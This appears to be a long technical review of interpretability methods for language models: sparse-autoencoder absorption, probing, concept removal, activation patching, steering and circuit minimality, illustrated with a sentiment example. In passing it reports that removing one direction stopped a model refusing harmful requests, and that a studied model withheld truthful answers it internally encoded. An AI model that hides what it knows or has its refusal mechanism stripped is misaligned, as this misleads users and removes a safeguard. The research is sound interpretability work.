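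In feature absorption, a sparse autoencoder's feature for a common concept does not activate when a rarer concept that implies it is present. This happens because training penalizes feature activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for "short" is their sum. An autoencoder that uses one feature for each direction is penalized for two units of activity. If it uses a single feature that points along the sum, it reconstructs the activation just as well and is penalized for only √2, or about 1.41 units. Combining them this way doesn't reduce the penalty for concepts that occur independently. In an artificial test with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they were independent. When one appeared only together with a more common one, the autoencoder's feature for the common one failed to activate whenever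 the rarer one was present.

A review that reports an electric shock from a kettle is always negative. An autoencoder may therefore include the negative sentiment in its "electric shock" feature, so that its "negative sentiment" feature doesn't activate on the reviews the retailer most needs to see. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called absorption, in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, also counts partial absorption and cases where several features take the main feature's place.

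The feature closest to a concept may be silent on some examples because of absorption, or because the autoencoder has no feature for that concept. The second was true of the very sparse autoencoders in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), where the features closest to a letter were active on only 9 to 70 per cent of its words and no other feature made up for the rest.

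*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for something close to the reverse, where a dictionary keeps the general concept, such as fruit, and loses the specific ones, such as apple and pear. Suppose k specific concepts are active, each adding a part of size α to what they share, and the autoencoder pays λ per active feature. Keeping only the general feature costs λ plus an error of kα². Keeping all the specific ones costs kλ. The general feature alone is cheaper when

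λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With three active concepts and α = 0.5, this happens when λ exceeds 0.375. A researcher who reports absorption should therefore name the missing concept.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries, reduce the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. But according to *Feature Hedging* (2025), they also make general features include parts of the specific concepts that often accompany them. A "negative sentiment" feature might then respond to text about electric shocks that it previously missed, but also to text about electricity.

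### Flies and small dark moving things

Philosophers know this difficulty as Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, and its best-known example is a frog. The frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets moved past it. Some state in its brain triggers the snap. If that state means "fly", the frog is wrong about the pellet, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right, even though it gets no food.

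Fred Dretske's first answer, in 1981, was that content is fixed while an animal learns. A state means whatever it reliably indicated during training, and it can be wrong only afterwards. Fodor replied that this ignores what would have happened if a badly lit horse had appeared during training, since it would have set off the "dog" state too. Klein's probes illustrate Fodor's point. During training, "good service" nearly always came with good food, so the training data alone don't determine which of the two a probe's score would follow when only one was present.

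Dretske later appealed to function, as do the teleosemantic theories that Landau and Keren describe. Fodor objected that in a pond where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, natural selection gives no basis for choosing one description of the function over the other. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the state. Snapping benefited the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed food, and being small and dark did not make an object nourishing. On her account the state means something like "frog food", even if the frog often mistakes pellets for food. Applying this to the sentiment direction would mean asking what must be true of a review for the later layers to do their job well when they rely on the score. If the score helps to predict "I'm sending it back" even after cheerful wording, the customer's verdict explains the success better than the wording does.

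Fodor's own solution was that one connection depends on the other. Badly lit horses trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would trigger it even if horses didn't. Researchers can't rerun the evolution of frogs in an environment full of pellets, but they can retrain a small network on text in which cheerful words no longer go with favourable verdicts, and see which one still triggers the state. However, the retrained network is a different network, so the result may not apply to the original.

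### Whether more inputs can settle the content

Researchers can distinguish two concepts by testing more inputs, as long as the concepts differ on some text that a person can write. Politeness and sentiment differ on many texts, so a few hundred carefully chosen pairs can show which of them a score follows. The conclusion is never quite certain. A direction that makes no mistakes on 300 randomly drawn pairs could still have an error rate of 1 per cent, and the test covers only pairs of that sort.

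Testing more inputs can't settle whether a direction means "positive" or "positive, or sarcastic in cheerful words" if both interpretations predict the same scores. The second description could fit ten thousand reviews perfectly, and the next ten thousand as well. But someone who thinks the direction means "positive" can predict those same scores and treat the high ones for sarcastic reviews as the network's errors.

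Many philosophical theories hold that a state's content depends on more than the information it carries. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that theories of content rely on information, on use, or on both, and that the common way of reading a network's activations corresponds to the information part. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents externalism, the view that a state's content depends partly on its connections to the world and society. If externalism is right, two networks with identical activations could represent different things, and no test limited to inputs and activations would reveal the difference.

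So input tests narrow down which concept the network represents, but they don't settle it. They are enough for the retailer, who only needs to know that the score follows the verdict and fails on sarcasm. But an engineer who says the model misread a sarcastic customer also has to justify calling the high score an error, and input tests can't provide that justification.

### Choosing which nuisances to test

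Researchers can't test every alternative concept, but they can use a procedure that others can check to choose the ones that are most likely and would most weaken the claim.

1. Decide what belongs to the concept. People express dissatisfaction partly through words like "not", and replacing "not good" with "bad" may sharpen the opinion. A sentiment score that moves a little after such an edit may be correct.
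2. List the candidates. The source of the labels will suggest some. If they are star ratings, late delivery is a candidate. The probe's worst mistakes will suggest others, and so will the person who means to rely on it. The retailer would name politeness.
3. Count how often each candidate agrees with the target in the probe's own training data. Klein's first-person result shows that intuition about ordinary reviews is no substitute. If politeness agrees with sentiment in 60 per cent of reviews, a score that followed politeness alone couldn't be more than 60 per cent accurate, so it can't be the whole explanation for a probe that reaches 90. It can still be part of the score, as in T + 0.5N.
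4. Test first the candidates that agree most often with the target or would do most harm if confused with it. For the retailer, politeness comes before length even if length is more strongly correlated.
5. Edit each nuisance in both directions and have readers who haven't seen the scores confirm that the target is unchanged. Add placebo edits of about the same size, and edits to the target itself as a positive control. Report the average shift with its sign and also the average size of the shifts, since opposite changes can cancel out.
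6. Where no clean edit exists, compare existing texts that share the target label. Klein tried to replace mentions of Muslims and of gay people in online comments to see whether a toxicity score would change. The judges rejected most of the edits, because changing the group often changed the claim being made about it. Existing comments were still informative. When the training data linked these groups with toxicity, the most accurate probes ranked harmless comments about them above toxic comments that mentioned neither.
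7. If the score fails, balance the training data or remove the nuisance direction, then repeat the tests on new texts. Include a nuisance that played no part in the repair.

The published claim should list the alternative concepts tested, the shift for each, and any plausible alternatives left untested. If the claim reads "It tracks sentiment, not politeness or length; sarcasm was not tested," the retailer knows that sarcastic reviews still need a human reader.

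## Testing whether the network uses what was found

A score can change with the customer's verdict through every edit and still have no effect on the model's reply, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but disconnecting it doesn't slow the car down. To find out whether the sentiment direction affects the reply, a researcher has to change the internal state and see what the model then does.

The difference between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses appears even in small networks trained on simple tasks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* describes networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the correct structure is known exactly. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested and which bracket had to close next, but interventions showed that these decodable signals had different causal roles.

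### Removing the information

One way to test for use is to remove a concept and look for what the model can no longer do. Elazar and colleagues named it amnesic probing in 2021. For the sentiment direction, it would go as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for sentiment and call its direction w.
2. Delete the part of the activation that lies along w, which gives h′ = h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left. It will often find sentiment along another direction, so delete that one too, and continue until no linear probe beats guessing.
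4. Let the later layers finish the reply from the edited activation.
5. Repeat the experiment with the same number of random directions, to see how much damage any deletion of that size does.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives a short history of concept removal and notes what was new about this method, which measures how the model's behaviour changes after a concept is deleted. The fall in probe accuracy only confirms that the deletion worked. Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing it affected BERT's behaviour.

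Step 2 sets the score to zero, which isn't always neutral. If complaints score about 4 and praise about 6, zero is far below even the complaints, and the model may respond as if every customer were furious. Setting the score to 5 is safer.

The result is positive, meaning the model needed something in the deleted directions, if the model stops matching thanks and apologies to the right customers but still writes fluently about kettles, and if random deletions have much less effect. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) also requires that removal damage the targeted meaning selectively and not the output in general. In a well-known positive case, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that governs whether a language model refuses harmful requests. Removing it from every layer stopped the refusals.

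If deleting the information doesn't change the model's replies, the model may never have used that information. But the deletion may also have left a copy that a nonlinear layer can still read, or backup components may have compensated for the loss.

### Removing too little and damaging too much

Both faults can be measured. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls an intervention complete if it fully transforms the targeted concept and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. The paper judges both with validation probes trained on separate data, so that an intervention can't score well just by changing the output of the probe that guided it.

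Suppose a researcher edits a happy review's activation to make it "negative", and a validation probe then gives "negative" a probability of 0.9. The goal was 1. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A politeness probe gave "polite" 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 after it. Selectivity is 1 minus that change divided by the largest change possible, 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

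2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) = 0.82.

The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is low if either one is low. For example, an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but not complete.

They tried six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the nuisance was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). The table gives results for four of the methods at their best settings in the final layer.

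| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes linear directions one after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes a small subspace found by optimization | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the opposite side of INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nudges every number in the activation to convince a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

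Making any of the methods stronger eventually made it less selective. The nonlinear methods were more reliable up to the ninth layer, while AlterRep was more reliable in the last three.

INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, so the gap between them comes from what each does to the activation. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion has an inherent problem. Changing "boy" from singular to plural gives the activation of a possible sentence containing "boys", but deleting its number gives an activation that matches no English sentence, since every subject has a number. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so their outputs may be unreliable, and INLP may remove the concept more completely than its score indicates. The network's later layers were not trained on them either, which is a good reason to prefer switching a concept's value to deleting it.

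*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and reports that its method is more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient methods on most of the tests.

### Swapping states between inputs

The safest source for a "positive" state is a positive review. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source review, records an activation, and copies it into the same place while the model processes a different review, the base. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, expresses the result as a recovered fraction,

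(patched − base) / (source − base),

where each term is a measure of the output. Let the measure be how strongly the model favours thanking over apologizing. If it is 4 for the happy source, −2 for the angry base and 2.5 after the swap, the patch recovers 4.5/6 = 75 per cent of the difference.

Swapping a whole activation doesn't show which part of it affected the output. Just before the model writes its first word, the activation in a late layer determines that word, so copying the activation will copy the word, whatever led the model to produce it. To test the sentiment direction, the researcher should swap only the score, which gives h_base + (s_source − s_base)w and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged.

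*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a successful swap of this kind, using 120 pairs of prompts that Qwen3-8B had to treat as "locked" or "unlocked". The researchers computed the average activation difference between such pairs in separate training data, then patched only along that direction at the final token. This had about the same effect as patching the full activation. Patching along random directions recovered none of the effect, even though the state could be decoded from some of them well above chance.

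If swapping only the part of the activation along the direction has no effect, the researcher should swap the whole activation. If that changes the reply, the model uses something at that point that the direction doesn't capture. If the reply still doesn't change, the information may have reached the output from another layer or another word.

### Counting the swaps that come out right

The output has to change in the specific way the claim predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the claimed concept predicts. To calculate it, the researcher first has to write down a small algorithm that the network supposedly follows. For the retailer's model, the algorithm might be to determine the verdict, determine the customer's language, and then write thanks or an apology in that language. The direction is supposed to represent only the verdict.

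| Base review | Source of the score | Predicted reply | Actual reply | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, French | Favourable, English | Thanks in French | Thanks in French | Yes |
| Favourable, English | Unfavourable, French | Apology in English | Apology in English | Yes |
| Unfavourable, English | Favourable, French | Thanks in English | Thanks in French | No |
| Favourable, French | Favourable, English | Thanks in French | Thanks in French | Yes |

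Three of these four invented swaps match, so the accuracy is 75 per cent. The first three are harder tests because neither review would normally receive the predicted reply. The third swap doesn't match because swapping the direction transferred the language as well as the verdict. The last swap would have matched without any intervention, and excluding it lowers the accuracy to two in three. Researchers should therefore report how often the model would match without intervention. High accuracy is also weaker evidence if researchers can choose an arbitrarily complicated map between the activations and the algorithm.

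An intervention's effect on an internal readout can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), researchers patched one component of a model, which moved a readout of the language the model was dealing with towards the source's language. The model newly produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 when they patched its full running state at the same layer. In another comparison, three components moved the readout by nearly equal amounts, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of seven.

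### A swap that opens a dormant pathway

A swap can mislead even when it produces the predicted output. Makelov and colleagues showed how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), and a two-dimensional example is enough to illustrate the problem.

Suppose part of a layer's activation is a pair of numbers (a, b). The first is 1 for praise and −1 for complaints, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, though later layers would react to it if it changed. The model handles sentiment somewhere else, through a number c that is also 1 for praise and −1 for complaints. It writes thanks if

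R = c + 2b

is positive and an apology if R is negative. On a complaint the pair is (−1, 0), and R = −1.

Now the researcher swaps in the score from a happy review along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The score is 1/√2 on the happy review and −1/√2 on the complaint, a difference of √2. The swap therefore adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the complaint's pair, giving (0, 1). R becomes −1 + 2 = 1, its value for praise, and the model's reply thanks the customer who complained. The diagonal also decodes sentiment perfectly. But it produces both results by combining a number the model doesn't use with one that normally never varies, and the swap leaves the model's own route through c unchanged.

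One warning sign in this example is that swapping the entire pair, which turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), leaves R at −1. Swapping part of the activation therefore has a large effect, while swapping all of it has none. Also, no review produces the edited state (0, 1). Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2. A method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect when swapped is especially likely to find them, because any dormant pathway it activates adds to that effect.

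In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, so a test based on it would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

A check can easily be too strict. Suppose praise gives (a, b) = (1, 1), complaints give (0, 0), and a later unit responds only when a + b exceeds 1.5. Starting from a complaint, swapping in either number alone from praise does not activate the unit, but swapping along the diagonal does. Anyone who rejects a direction because its parts have no effect on their own would reject this one, even though the model uses it. Swapping the whole pair also works here, and both numbers vary with sentiment on ordinary reviews. These two facts are easy to check, and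 reporting them answers most of the worry whichever side is right about the definition.

### Steering along the direction

In steering, the researcher adds αw to the activation and reads the reply, without needing a source review. If the reply becomes warmer as α rises, and adding equally large vectors in control directions doesn't have this effect, the later layers respond to the direction in a way consistent with the sentiment claim.

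A steered model may still be responding only to states it never produces by itself. Suppose complaints score about −2 and praise about 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A push of α = 4 moves a typical complaint to where praise usually lies. A push of 40 moves it 36 standard deviations beyond that point. The model may produce very enthusiastic text there, but its ordinary behavior doesn't depend on how it handles such a score. Even a push of 4 leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and the combination may be as unnatural as (0, 1) was. A steering result should therefore state α as a multiple of the natural gap between the groups. Eftekharizadeh also rules out raising the strength until the text changes, because that is searching for a success.

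A different concept can also explain a positive result. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2026) reports that steering vectors shift models' judgements of whether an argument is valid. If a model confuses validity with plausibility, a vector that makes arguments seem more plausible could have the same effect.

Negative results are harder to interpret, and a positive control helps most with them. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model towards a different answer from the one it was about to give. The researchers had planned a control to test whether the method could change any answers when applied where the model writes them. It changed none of 400, using steering vectors 0.4 times as long as the activation. They rightly declared the experiment uninterpretable, because a method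 that changes no answers can't show that the model doesn't use a particular direction.

The result also depends on which output is measured. As Eftekharizadeh points out, a model that always writes its most probable next word gives the same text until another word overtakes it. If steering raises "sorry" from 10 to 45 per cent while "thanks" stays at 55, the text doesn't change, so the large effect is visible only in the probabilities. But a shift in the probabilities at one position doesn't show that the finished reply would differ.

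A concept can also have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same sparse autoencoder feature from Gemma-2-2B in many texts and compared how the model's next-word preferences changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, usually had effects that spread over several directions. Features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, presumably because the word to be copied was different each time. Similarly, steering towards negative sentiment ought to favour "sorry" in an English reply and "désolé" in a French one, so a researcher who measured only "sorry" would wrongly call the direction unreliable.

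### Readable long before it can be steered

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared decodability, behaviour and steering in Pythia language models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using four families of tasks and eight checkpoints saved during training. At every model size, a linear probe recovered the answer with an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. The models' own outputs reflected the answer only much later in training, and the largest model reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. Steering along the probe's direction had no meaningful effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

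The clearest steering success, in the largest model after 8,000 steps, was 2.49 standard errors above zero. This is weak evidence of a brief period of control, because 48 independent tests would produce at least one result that high about a quarter of the time even if steering never worked. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar gap in a study of Gemma and the realization effect, a human tendency to take different risks after losses on paper than after settled losses. The researchers could read the relevant state from the activations, but steering it didn't control the model's choices.

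Xun concludes that the models increasingly encode the variable in their activations but use it less and less when producing output. The steering results don't quite establish the decline in use, because the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose two numbers in the activation are (t + n, n), where t is sentiment and n is something else, such as length. A probe recovers t perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose the later layers add the two numbers and get t + 2n. Steering along (1, −1) raises the first number as much as it lowers the second, so the sum doesn't change, even though it depends on t. Steering along (1, 0), the average difference between positive and negative reviews, would have revealed that dependence. A direction of that kind nearly matched the full patch in *Computation, Not Memory*.

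Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined two of the same models without steering them. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction error is to small changes along a concept's directions, using random directions and probes for meaningless labels as baselines. For most of their 12 concepts, sensitivity peaked at or before the point in training where decodability rose fastest. This looks like the opposite of Xun's order, since use came before decodability. But for the concepts with category labels, such as parts of speech, most of the peaks fell between steps 64 and 1,000, before Xun's first checkpoint. The two studies also measure different things, since prediction error on ordinary text can depend on a concept that has little influence on the answer to a particular task. Several concepts lost some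 of this sensitivity later in training while remaining easy to decode, which agrees with Xun's findings.

### Making the model misread a review

The tests so far check whether the network uses the representation. Harding also requires that a representation can be wrong. To find evidence of this, the researcher gives the model a false state and looks for the corresponding mistake. They take a favourable review and set the score to a value typical of complaints, while holding the named rivals steady. They predict that the model will apologize and perhaps offer a refund, but still write about the kettle and in the customer's language. They also predict that it will guess low if asked how many stars the customer probably gave.

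The edited model's behaviour is best compared with its behaviour on reviews that really are unfavourable. Suppose that, on 100 favourable reviews, editing the internal state to represent an unfavourable review produces 82 apologies, rewriting the reviews as complaints produces 90, and an equally large edit along a scrambled-label direction produces 3. The later layers are then processing the false state much as they would process one produced by a real complaint. If the replies turn into gibberish, the edit has only disrupted the network. If they stay cheerful, the model may be taking the verdict from elsewhere, or the edit may have been too weak.

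Canby and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6 per cent of the time. When AlterRep switched the subject's number in the final layer, accuracy fell almost to zero at most settings. A model that had only lost the subject's number should have been right about half the time, so BERT was choosing the verb for the wrong number. However, the final layer leads directly to the choice of word, so the switch may have changed the verb's form without changing how BERT represented the subject. The same result in a middle layer would be stronger evidence.

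Causing an error also doesn't show that the model makes this mistake on its own. To show that, the researcher has to correct errors the model makes naturally. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an early example from a network that often matched verbs to the wrong noun. Researchers trained a probe for grammatical number and, where the network had failed, adjusted the activation in the direction the probe indicated, which improved the network's accuracy. The same test for sentiment would be to correct the score of the sarcastic kettle review.

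### How much confidence the counts deserve

Every result in these tests is an average over a sample of inputs and interventions. Asiaee treats it as an estimate of the average score, between 0 and 1, over a population of inputs and a population of interventions. The first requirement is to state both populations. The same network can have two different accuracies, both correct, because swapping each of an algorithm's variables with a probability of 0.1 is a milder test than swapping each with a probability of 0.5.

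If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/ε) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − ε. With 400 swaps and ε = 0.05, the margin is 6.8 percentage points, so an accuracy of 75 per cent means somewhere between about 68 and 82. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,600 swaps.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − ε, all contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version replaces ε at the nth swap with 6ε/(π²n²), which sums to ε over all n. After 400 swaps, the margin is 14.2 points, about twice the margin for a single check. A more elaborate version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

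Researchers may also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail. They can draw half the swaps from the stated population and half from areas where they suspect failures, then weight each result by the swap's probability in the stated population divided by its actual probability of selection. No weight can exceed 2, and the weighted average still estimates the original quantity. Asiaee applied these methods to networks that recognize digits and to circuits in GPT-2, and found that some apparent differences between competing methods lacked statistical support.

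The same approach makes a null result more informative. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model never answered truthfully in conversations with a supposed rival, yet a linear readout recovered the truth from it perfectly. Adding the truth direction, in amounts up to 8.6 per cent of the activation's typical length, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at each strength. If the real rate were above 0.3 per cent, 1,000 straight failures would have been less than 5 per cent likely. The bound is exact for those strengths, but the model gave no truthful answers before steering either, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthfulness.

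## Finding the smallest part of the network that carries the concept

If swapping part of an activation between a happy review and an angry one changes the model's reply as predicted, that part contains something the model uses. It may also contain a lot that the model doesn't use, or uses for something else. Researchers usually call the requirement to exclude these extras "minimality", but they use the word for two different requirements. One is that every part of the network named in the claim should help to carry the concept. The other is that the description of how the activations relate to the concept should be no more complex than needed to fit the data. A claim can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a claim about a single neuron may name no unnecessary parts of the network, but a researcher might need a long table to say which of the neuron's values mean "positive".

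### Why idle parts are hard to notice

In a common test of sufficiency, the researcher keeps the set of parts named in the claim, C, replaces everything else in the network with its average activation, and measures how well the network still does its task, F(C). For example, F(C) might be the share of reviews that the model correctly answers with thanks or an apology. If C is the whole network, the researcher replaces nothing and the claim passes perfectly. F(C) also tends to rise as C grows, because each added part restores some of the original computation. A researcher who isn't sure whether a part belongs can therefore include it with little risk of failing the test, but the claim then locates sentiment less precisely. If one of the extra parts carries politeness, anyone who edits "sentiment" will edit politeness too.

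A leave-one-out test guards against this. It requires

F(C) − F(C without c) > δ for every part c in C.

The margin δ should be larger than the differences that chance produces, which the researcher can estimate with null models. If ten directions together give an accuracy of 0.95, and removing one leaves it at 0.95, that direction counts as idle under the test and the researcher drops it from the claim.

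### When either of two parts is enough

Now suppose that units A and B both carry the customer's verdict, and that the later layers need only one of them.

| Units left working | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

Removing either A or B alone does not lower accuracy, so the leave-one-out test counts both units as idle, even though accuracy falls to chance when both are removed. The test would accept the claim that A alone carries the concept, because removing A from a set that contains only A lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.50. It would accept the same claim about B for the same reason, and would reject only the true claim, that both units carry the concept.

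Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in GPT-2 small, as they report in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied texts in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and the last words are "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They traced the model's prediction of the correct name to 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word's activation to another's. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from that name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Their measure, F, was the average difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. In the intact model, F was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

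When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over. They picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, and the other four behaved in more varied ways. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

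They therefore used a more forgiving test of minimality. A part c passes if there is some set K of other parts for which

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and c)|

is large. For unit A, K can be unit B, and the difference is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The bars mark the absolute value, which matters because some heads in the circuit push against the right answer. Every head passed, though some accounted for only about 1 per cent of the original score difference.

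This test can give false positives. With 26 heads, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets K for each head, and a long enough search may find one that makes an idle head look important. Researchers should choose K for a reason they can state, for example because its members seem to do the same job as c.

A claim can also leave too much out. Wang and colleagues call a circuit C complete if it behaves like the full model M whatever set K they remove from both, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is always small. A claim that names only unit A isn't complete, because removing A reduces the claimed circuit to chance while the model still scores 0.95. Their own circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original difference.

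A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, scored within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46. But removing heads at random easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency would therefore have chosen the less complete circuit.

### What belongs to a mechanism

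*Case Study*, an evaluation of this circuit on the Mechanistic Validity website, rates its minimality as "complicated". The backup name movers are unnecessary while the main ones work, so whether they belong in the circuit depends on how one defines minimality.

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about biological mechanisms. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing either one changes the other. The sentiment direction meets this criterion if editing the score changes how the model answers a customer, and if making the model answer an angry customer instead of a happy one changes the score. Craver also used the criterion to exclude parts. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, recall his example of blood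 flow in the brain, which increases when someone performs a mental task. Preventing the increase wouldn't stop the person from performing the task, so the blood flow isn't part of the mechanism. By the same criterion, a direction that follows sentiment but has no effect on any reply isn't part of the mechanism that produces the replies.

Kidneys are a harder case because either one can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone. Removing one has no effect, yet both belong to the mechanism. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich therefore offer a revised set of experiments only as sufficient evidence that a part belongs, so a part that fails them may still belong. Baumgartner and Casini object that such a criterion can't exclude anything, so it can't distinguish an explanation that lists only the relevant parts from one that also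 includes irrelevant ones. This is a serious drawback if the criterion is used to test minimality.

Removing the second kidney as well would show that both matter, just as removing B shows that A does. But both kidneys work all the time, whereas a backup head may do little until the main heads fail. Removal alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but researchers can do so by recording what each part contributes in the intact network. An engineer who wants to explain why the model thanked an angry customer should name the parts that contributed to that response. Someone who wants to stop the model from using sentiment at all also has to find the backups.

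### Several vehicles that fit equally well

Even with no idle parts, there may be more than one correct answer. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always have the same value t, so that h = (t, t). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their average, (½, ½), all give a score of t. If t follows sentiment perfectly, so do all three scores, and testing more reviews won't distinguish the directions.

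The directions differ in what remains after a researcher deletes them. Deleting the part of the activation (t, t) along (1, 0) leaves (0, t), which still contains a perfect copy of the sentiment. Deleting the part along the average leaves (0, 0). Swapping scores can also help distinguish the directions. If the later layers read only the first coordinate, swapping the score along (0, 1) won't change the reply.

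Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, turn this difference into a measurement. They call a concept contained in a subspace if a probe can recover it from inside the subspace (retention) but not from what is left outside (leakage). They call the subspace disentangled from a second concept if a probe can't recover that concept from inside (purity), and if deleting the subspace doesn't make it harder to recover from outside (low interference). They compared five ways of finding a subspace:

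- an ordinary probe;
- linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the classes widely relative to the spread within each class;
- the main directions along which the class averages differ;
- the directions in which activations vary together with the labels;
- LEACE, which refines the previous method by taking account of how the activations themselves vary, and guarantees that no linear probe can recover the concept from what is left of the data used to fit it.

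The table gives their accuracies, in per cent, for the probe and LEACE. The activations for gender come from the text model BERT, run on short biographies. Those for phones (the individual sounds of speech) and speaker identity come from the speech model HuBERT.

| Concept | Method | Inside the subspace | Outside it | Whole activation | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
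| Gender | Probe | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 53.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 99.1 | 53.5 |
| Phone | Probe | 87.0 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 7.8 |
| Phone | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 87.8 | 7.8 |
| Speaker | Probe | 47.3 | 63.0 | 79.9 | 2.7 |
| Speaker | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 79.9 | 2.7 |

For gender, the subspace is a single direction. Deleting it would barely reduce what a new probe could recover, but a researcher who found it with an ordinary probe could report 99.3 per cent accuracy and might call it *the* gender direction. The same could easily be true of the sentiment direction, which also came from a probe.

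The LEACE subspaces contained information about phones fairly well, but not information about speakers. Naowarat and colleagues fitted the speaker subspace to 40 people and tested it on 40 others. When they fitted it to the same people they tested, containment was nearly perfect, so the difficulty was finding a small subspace that also works for new voices. The phone and speaker subspaces were still well disentangled. For instance, deleting the speaker subspace hardly affected phone recognition.

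Disentanglement can be one-sided. A probe could not predict a person's profession from the gender direction, but a probe could predict gender from LEACE's profession subspace with 73 per cent accuracy. So a researcher who finds no trace of the product in the sentiment direction can't assume that the product subspace contains no sentiment. All these measurements used linear probes, so they test whether information can be decoded, not whether the network uses it.

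### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

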